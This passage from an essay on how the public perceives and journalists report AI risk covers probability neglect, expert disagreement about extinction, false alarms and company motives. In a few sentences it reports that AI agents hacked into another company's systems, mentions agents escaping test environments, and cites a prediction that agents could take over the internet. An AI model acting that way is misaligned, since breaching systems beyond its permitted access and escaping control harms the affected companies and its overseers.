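Another of their examples, the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State, is still in dispute. In the late 1970s, fear of buried chemical waste led the authorities to move hundreds of families out. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the site was ever a significant danger. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,181 people and found no clear difference in overall death rates. Deaths from heart attacks were 39% above the state rate, though not clearly above the rate in the surrounding county. Clapp's editorial on the study, *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*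 (2009), also treats the matter as unsettled.

Cascades can also spread true beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, citing the American civil rights movement as one example. So evidence that worry about AI spread from person to person would not show that the worry is mistaken.

### When the odds stop mattering

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Unlike the availability heuristic, which can lead people to misjudge the odds, probability neglect can occur even when people know them.

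The clearest demonstration comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment with some chance of a bad outcome. These are the median answers:

| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Sunstein (2002) asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average from $71 to $194. When he described it in gruesome terms, the average rose from $133 to $241. This was a smaller proportional increase, but the difference between the two conditions could be due to chance. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports that payments to remove a vividly described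 arsenic risk "did not vary" with a tenfold change in it. In the 2002 data, that is true only of the median. The students chose from seven fixed amounts, so many of them could have changed their answers without changing the median.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year. This switch to driving is a standard example of probability neglect, but an imperfect one, because in the first weeks nobody knew whether more attacks were coming.

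If people neglect probability when they think about AI, a 1% chance of extinction will worry them about as much as a 30% chance. In the German survey, people's risk ratings had no clear relation to likelihood, which is weak evidence of probability neglect. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same scenario with different odds.

### Dangers without examples

The same habits of mind can make people worry too little. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then fall as memories fade. Nobody can recall an example of an unprecedented danger such as human extinction, however likely it is.

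People also tend to treat small risks as zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, people learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in 4 million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the same risk adds up to about one in 100.

A run of successes can hide a serious danger, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Price (2024) recalls in *Big bang, low bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100 launches. Before the explosion, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster. The chance of such a record was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the risk was one in 100,000, so the safe flights did little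 to show which figure was correct. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence of safety. They may be even weaker evidence, because each new generation of AI is more capable than the earlier systems that caused no catastrophe.

Social pressure can also keep concern too low. If researchers expect ridicule for mentioning extinction, they stay silent, and others take their silence to mean that nobody is worried. The Center for AI Safety said it published its 2023 statement partly to show experts how many others took the risk seriously.

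### A small chance of a very large harm

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He sums this up as "big bang, low bar". In its simplest form, a precaution is worth taking if

probability of the harm × size of the harm it would prevent > cost of the precaution

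With 8 billion people alive, a precaution that removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Price concludes that, unlike people who want to investigate the risk from AI, those who dismiss it need to be almost certain that they are right.

He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. But it is unclear what corresponds to a flight. It could be the release of one AI model, a day of using it, or the whole development of advanced AI. A risk of one in 10 million per day is about one in 27,000 per year.

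The obvious objection to multiplying a harm's size by its probability is that unfounded scenarios can also qualify as serious risks. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to kill trillions of people by magic if they refuse. If the number is large enough, the formula implies that the person should hand over the wallet, however absurd the threat.

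Price replies that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. AI differs from the mugger's case because many who warn about it helped develop it, and some of the failures they describe have already happened on a small scale. The argument then depends on whether the experts' estimates are any good, and we can't settle that by setting a low bar for concern.

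Price's principle also doesn't determine which policy is best. If a slowdown delayed cures for common diseases or gave the lead to a less careful developer, the harm could be enormous too. The case is stronger for precautions with small downsides. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* argues that health officials can tolerate many false alarms if each one leads only to a check that laboratories are prepared, but that they need more confidence before they reorganise health services. By the same reasoning, outside testing of AI systems requires less evidence of danger than a halt to their development.

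### Why concern about AI is hard to calibrate

We can't say whether the public worries too much or too little about AI without knowing how large the risks are. Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and more than a third put it at 10% or higher. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Even 0.38% is far above Price's threshold, so this disagreement matters more for deciding how much to give up than for deciding whether to pay attention.

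For present harms, the usual problem is a missing base rate, meaning how often something happens among all the cases in which it could. When the *New York Times* covered Porcha Woodruff's arrest, it could count six known false accusations based on facial recognition, but nobody knew how many searches police had run across the country or how many mistakes had never come to light. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws mostly on news reports, so its count can rise because journalists pay more attention.

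Companies sometimes have better figures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Reporters could present the number in several ways:

| Version | What readers learn |
|---|---|
| Count alone | About 1.2 million people a week |
| With a denominator | 0.15% of 800 million weekly users, or about one in 670 |
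| With a comparison | In 2023, about 5% of American adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year |

The count is alarming and the percentage reassuring, though both describe the same people. The comparison suggests many users would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT. But it is rough, because the comparison figure covers a year rather than a week, Americans rather than users worldwide, and serious thoughts rather than signs of planning or intent.

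None of these figures measures harm done by ChatGPT. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many people were worse off after the conversation than they would have been without it, and how many were better off. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in 100 of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. Sunstein similarly points out that one person can reasonably ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people should expect 400 cases.

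### False alarms and trust

A false alarm causes worry, and it does further harm if people ignore the next warning. That may be why Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found more deaths where false warnings were common. But they compared places and didn't observe how individuals responded to warnings, so other differences between the places may explain part of the link.

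Missed disasters can damage trust more than false alarms do. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares the 1976 evacuation around the volcano La Soufrière with the failure to warn people before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia. The eruption expected at La Soufrière never came, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. At Nevado del Ruiz, mudflows killed more than 20,000 people, and the failure to warn them brought lasting criticism. The paper also reports that people lose faith in warnings fastest when they take them as yes-or-no predictions. It suggests presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do.

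An experiment published in 2015 by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn supports this recommendation. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not make them significantly more likely to follow the advice. Telling them the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions.

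Warnings about AI can include probabilities, but a single forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe is almost impossible to check. If no catastrophe happens, the estimate could have been right or far too high. Forecasters could earn trust by also making predictions about smaller events, such as how many AI agents will escape from test environments in the next six months, and publishing how accurate those predictions were.

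### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Experts often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

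| Across the four experiments | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a numerical range | −0.15 SD | −0.03 SD (may be chance) |
| Saying only that the number is uncertain | −0.55 SD | −0.21 SD |

A range therefore reduced trust only a little, less than a vague statement did. The team also ran an experiment in a real online BBC News article, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

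In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, included projections of deaths, which are closer to warnings about AI. Giving a range again did little damage to trust. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths.

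These results may not hold for estimates of extinction risk. Each range showed the uncertainty around a single estimate, though some were wide (Kerr and colleagues gave 10% to 34% around an estimate of 17%). A range from 0.38% to 5% or more reflects disagreement between experts. In 2020 Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty and found that reports of disagreement among experts usually had negative effects, while error ranges usually did not. A journalist who reports the disagreement over AI may therefore lose some readers' trust, but leaving it out would mislead them.

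### Who benefits from the warning

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about their products because the warnings benefit the companies. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 27 September, experts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and a say in their own oversight. Both were preparing to go public, and the midterm elections were weeks away. A shorter version, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who said the largest companies were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason".

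Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from current dangers, such as military AI. The AP reported that she also thought it drew attention away from uncontrolled hacking incidents. This second criticism doesn't fit Amodei's essay, which gave one such incident as a main reason to slow down.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it costs money, though a company about to sell shares might accept the expense to gain a reputation for caution.

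An AI company's motive for warning about a danger doesn't make the warning false. A reader can ask how much more likely the company would be to issue the warning if the danger were serious than if it weren't. Suppose she thinks the danger has a 20% chance of being serious, and that the company would warn the public with 90% probability if it is and 60% if it isn't. The warning should raise her estimate only to about 27%. If she thinks the company would be equally likely to issue the warning either way, it shouldn't change her estimate at all. Evidence that outsiders can check, such as records of what an AI agent did inside another company's computers, doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

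Price adds that people have a motive to discredit anyone whose warning would inconvenience them. President Trump, who has linked economic growth to the success of AI companies, called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

### Reporting the risk

The evidence for giving absolute numbers is strong. In 1995 British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk rose from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. Researchers later linked the scare to about 13,000 more abortions the following year. A report that an AI system "doubles" the risk of fraud or error should likewise include both rates.

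Time spans matter as well. In the seat-belt research, people who considered a lifetime of driving were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered one trip. Time spans are also easy to get wrong. Kuran and Sunstein write that the environmental group expected children exposed to Alar to develop cancer by age six, but the group's estimate was of lifetime cancers caused by exposure before that age. An estimate of extinction risk means little without a stated period, whether ten years, a century or all future time.

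Reporters should also separate events from predictions. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, while Amodei predicts that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. Readers who can't tell an event from a prediction can't judge either one, though no experiment has tested whether separating them improves readers' judgment about AI.

Most newsroom guidance on AI concerns how journalists may use it, not how to cover it. A 2022 checklist by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, based on more than 50 news articles, is an exception. It warns reporters against treating company spokespeople as neutral, making unjustified claims about future progress and reporting performance figures without stating their uncertainty. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, though the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that such wording has little immediate effect on opinions.

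A report on a danger can also tell readers what they or their government could do about it, since frightening messages work better on average when they describe an effective response. For suicides linked to chatbots, journalists have a closer model in the World Health Organization's advice to say where people can get help and to avoid describing the method. In 2010 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicide rates in Austria tended to fall after newspaper stories about people who had considered suicide but found another way to cope. The link doesn't prove that the stories saved lives, but an article about a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot can easily include a helpline number and instructions for setting parental controls.
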